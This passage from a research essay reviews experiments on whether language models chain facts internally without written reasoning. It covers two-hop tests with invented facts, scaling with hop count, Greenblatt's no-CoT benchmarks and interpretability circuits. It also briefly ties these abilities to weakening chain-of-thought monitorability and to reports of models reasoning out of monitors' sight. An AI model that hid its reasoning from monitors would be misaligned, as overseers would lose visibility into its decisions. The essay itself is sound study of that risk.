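Other studies change two factors at once. When Pruthi and colleagues added an identity operation to their letter codes, they introduced an algebraic property and also gave the test chains equivalents in the training data. Either change could explain the resulting jump in accuracy, though their experiments on shared classes suggest that the equivalents caused it.

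Chang and colleagues' second logit-lens run used f1 = f2 and all 2,500 first-step facts. This is close to version C, but it changed both factors at once. Training two more networks, one with only the shared function and one with only the separate facts, would show which change mattered. These experiments would also need to keep some facts out of the second step to test whether the network reuses its lookup.

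The full design is feasible but takes a fair amount of compute. Three versions and two types of network make six combinations. CTL++ suggests that each may need around 25 runs because success varies so much with the random seed, which makes about 150 runs before any controls. The networks can be small, but some forms of generalisation appear only after hundreds of thousands or even millions of training steps, so failure in a short run would not be conclusive.

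## Which mechanism do large pretrained language models use?

The tests in the previous section work because the experimenter writes the training set. But the training data for most large pretrained models are unpublished. Pruthi and colleagues point out that a high score on new combinations is then hard to interpret, because the training data may have included those combinations. Outside researchers can't compute k-coverage without the data either.

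Models could also answer natural questions with any of the three mechanisms. For example, the answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is Yoko Ono. A model may have read many sentences in which "the performer of 'Imagine'" and "John Lennon" were interchangeable, so it can swap one for the other. It may have read only that Ono's husband was Lennon, and rely on marriage being symmetric. It may look up the performer and then use the same lookup operation to find the spouse. Or it may have read an article about the song that mentions Ono, and so not need a second step.

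Researchers get around the unknown data by teaching a model invented facts or by asking about real facts that probably never appeared together.

### Teaching a pretrained model invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans fine-tuned four pretrained models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, each naming a person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They trained the models on all the individual facts, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

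The models answered these questions well with written steps, but all four scored at chance without them, although they had learned the individual facts. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability of the right answer, which was about the same as that of an answer taken from a different question.

Pattern matching could not have helped here. Each person is the spouse of only one other person, so "Russ's spouse" shares no context with another fragment that means Hay. Both facts are also isolated, and the pretrained models failed on them in the same way as ordinary small transformers.

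The test is hard, though, because Hay appears in only two facts and is never a bridge entity in training. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that so few two-hop questions per fact may give the model little reason to learn the two-step method. A failure on barely practised entities doesn't show that the model would fail on Lennon.

They also tried to force the first step by pushing the vector at layer 10 of Llama 3 8B towards the bridge entity during training on two-hop questions. The model learned to take this step for the training questions but not for new ones, and accuracy stayed at chance. The small networks, by contrast, usually completed the first step and failed at the second.

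### When one of the facts is real

In the most encouraging experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts connecting invented people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions, which combine an invented fact with a real one, such as "Who created Nadia's favourite programming language?". They used 17 data sets of about 20 facts each and did not train the model on any two-hop questions.

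| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The new fact alone | over 99% |
| The real fact alone | about 65% |
| Both, without written steps | about 20% |

If the model can answer the combined question only when it knows the real fact, it combined the two facts about 30% of the time. If some correct answers were lucky guesses, the true rate is somewhat lower. Still, no document could have contained the answers, because Nadia doesn't exist.

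Swapping fragments is also an unlikely explanation, since Nadia appears only in the new facts. The model seems to have passed the result of a newly learned lookup to a second lookup it already had. After long training, ordinary small transformers can also use an isolated fact at the first step if the second fact was used in combinations during training.

The two-copy account from the small networks would explain both results. Pretraining may have stored "Scala was created by Martin Odersky" where the second step can use it, whereas fine-tuning stored "Hay was born in Showing" only where it can be used to answer a direct question. Balesni and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they speculate that combining facts fails because the vector a model uses to output "Hay" may be unsuitable as the input to another lookup. Fu and colleagues later confirmed a fault of this kind in a small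 looped network.

A third experiment suggests that tests on real facts can mislead. When both facts of a pair always appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions without written steps. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate "Russ" directly with "Showing" because one followed the other in the text. The model also succeeded on some questions when the facts were in the prompt, mixed with ten irrelevant pairs, but then it doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights.

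### Each extra hop needs more data

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that models needed much more training to answer questions that chained more facts. A model that could apply one lookup repeatedly should need little extra training for longer chains of known facts. The researchers invented 500 people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "boss", and asked English questions that chained two, three or four relations. The training set included every individual fact. Most of their networks were 12-layer transformers with the GPT-2 design, trained from random weights.

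The table shows the smallest training set with which a network answered more than 80% of unseen questions.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (the only size tried) | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

When trained on half as many questions, the three-hop and four-hop networks scored below 7%. The number of training questions needed grew about tenfold with each hop, although the share of all questions the network had to see fell.

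Pretraining did not remove the problem when Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-2 on the same data. It needed as many questions as the network trained from scratch (200,000 and 2 million), and on a smaller data set it needed at least twice as many. They suspect they had not tuned its training settings well enough, and they did each run only once. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so this is only weak evidence about today's models.

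The cause seems to be the number of possible combinations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for the four-hop task. That version has 40,000 possible questions, the same number as the two-hop task. The network may also have learned the two fixed hops as one function, which would shorten the chain.

A further experiment replaced vectors inside a successful four-hop network. Changing the first bridge entity affected the answer mainly when the change was made in layer 1, and changing the second mainly in layers 2 and 3. Changes to later entities had their main effect in deeper layers. This is causal evidence that different layers handle different hops, which fits separate copies of the facts better than one shared lookup.

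Training a network on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones cut the number of four-hop questions it needed from 2 million to 100,000. Even counting the easier questions, it saw about a ninth as much data. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped only modestly. A large model's training data presumably contain many short chains of facts, but developers don't usually arrange them by number of hops.

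Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops, provided that the network's attention doesn't depend on the person the question starts from:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of precision, d the length of each vector and H the number of attention heads. For their network with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so for any realistic chain the theorem doesn't rule out a single layer. Their experiments are more informative. On the smaller data set, three layers were enough for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops.

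### What models can do without writing steps in 2026

In 2024, it was unclear whether large models could reliably combine two facts without writing out intermediate steps. They answered some questions about real facts correctly, but often failed on others even when they could answer each part separately. Memorised answers could explain much of their success.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, addressed the memorisation problem by removing questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. One question they study is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen "Scarlett Johansson" near "United States" could answer correctly without knowing the year.

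Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions from facts that are rarely related. To answer one of them, a model has to recall selenium's atomic number (34), identify the 34th US state to join the union (Kansas), and give that state's motto ("Ad astra per aspera"). Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
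|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because nobody outside Google can switch off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt used a prompt that discouraged reasoning and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but hidden reasoning could still have inflated the scores a little.

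Even the three-hop questions may sometimes need only two steps. An article about Kansas probably mentions both its motto and that it was the 34th state, so a model may have a direct link from one to the other, like the link from "Russ" to "Showing". Greenblatt tried to prevent such shortcuts, and Gemini's lower score on three hops suggests that the extra hop usually makes a question harder.

The models did better when they could look up facts in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on questions that asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. It scored 7.3% when asked for the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. On the same two kinds of question, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% and 36%. The small networks that Wang and colleagues trained could likewise compare two isolated facts but not chain them.

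Adding meaningless text after the question also helped. When the prompt continued with the numbers from 1 to 300, Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score rose from 18% to 34%. The extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute but no more layers, so any gain must come from work that the same layers can do in parallel.

Retrieval from the weights seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put a table of the facts needed for each hop in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So it could chain four lookups in one pass, at least when each was a simple search through text.

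These models are no longer the strongest. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

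This is a large jump, but we can't work out how many hops a problem needs from how many minutes it takes a student. A problem may take 40 minutes because it needs a long chain of steps, or because it needs many separate calculations that a transformer can do in parallel. Still, after this result we can't safely assume that the four-hop limit holds.

### Reuse inside a large model

Accuracy alone can't identify the mechanism, so the best evidence for reuse comes from studying the models' internals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports two-step circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside shortcut circuits that skip the intermediate step.

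In the best-known example, a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature is a pattern in the model's vectors that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Features for Texas become active, and the model answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is causal evidence that the model uses the bridge entity (the state) to find the capital.

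The model's reliance on the bridge entity isn't evidence that it uses one lookup for both steps, because the network from Wang and colleagues also relies on the bridge entity but stores separate copies of its facts. A pattern matcher that has learned to treat all descriptions of Texas alike could pass the same test.

In their work on addition, Lindsey and colleagues found something closer to a shared operator, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active both in ordinary sums and in text that only implied the sum, such as a citation where the model had to work out the year of a journal volume. The model therefore applies one learned piece of arithmetic in quite different contexts. However, this is sharing across positions, which the transformer architecture makes easy.

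Reusing an operation on its own result is harder, but a looped design could help a large model do it. According to Reece's *Astra* (2026), the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats this as a rumour. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is no more than twice as deep as in GPT-4. So even if Astra is looped, it probably can't take many more sequential steps than an ordinary large model.

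### Three explanations for the recent gains

The improvement since 2024 has at least three possible explanations. Newer models may have seen more of the test answers, or close equivalents. They may have seen enough varied text to cover more combinations by swapping. Or they may have become better at reusing operations.

Having seen the answers in training can raise a model's scores, as the LiveCodeBench experiment showed when equivalent programs leaked into fine-tuning. But it can't easily explain Greenblatt's results, since few documents connect selenium with the motto of Kansas, and it can't help a model answer questions about invented people like Nadia.

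Models that predict text better also seem to reason better in one pass, which is consistent with wider coverage. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that models do better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts unseen text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. Opus 4 scored 52% instead of 31% on two-hop questions when Greenblatt used better-known facts, which presumably appear in more contexts, but Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower with them.

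Perplexity doesn't distinguish coverage from reuse, because a model that reuses operations should also predict text better. The OpenAI researchers found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without written steps, so data are probably not the whole explanation.

There is some direct evidence for reuse, but it is limited. The Nadia experiment shows that a model can use a new fact as input to an existing lookup, and the addition feature shows that a model can use the same operation in many contexts. Neither shows a large model applying the same lookup twice in a row. The experiment with fully invented facts tested this most directly, and all four models failed.

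A fairer version of that test would teach a model two new facts about a familiar bridge entity, such as that Nadia's favourite language is Scala and that Scala's mascot is a heron, then ask for the mascot of Nadia's favourite language. The answer can't be in the pretraining data, and Nadia's name shares no contexts that would support a swap. But the model has had many chances to use Scala, unlike Hay, as an intermediate step. A model with one reusable lookup should succeed, while a model that needs a separate copy of the second fact should fail unless fine-tuning happens to store one.

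Another test is how many more training examples a model needs for each added hop. If it has a reusable lookup and enough layers, then once it has learned to chain three new facts, it should need few extra examples to chain four. If it relies on separate copies or on coverage, the number of examples needed should keep rising steeply, as it did for GPT-2. Repeating Yao and colleagues' experiment on a current model would show which is true, though the fine-tuning data must be new enough that the model can't have learned the answers in pretraining.

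To test the first explanation, researchers need a model with a public training set. They could search for documents that contain both ends of a chain and compare accuracy on questions with and without such documents. They would also have to look for paraphrases and for documents that link only part of the chain, because an article about Kansas can reduce a three-hop question to two hops.
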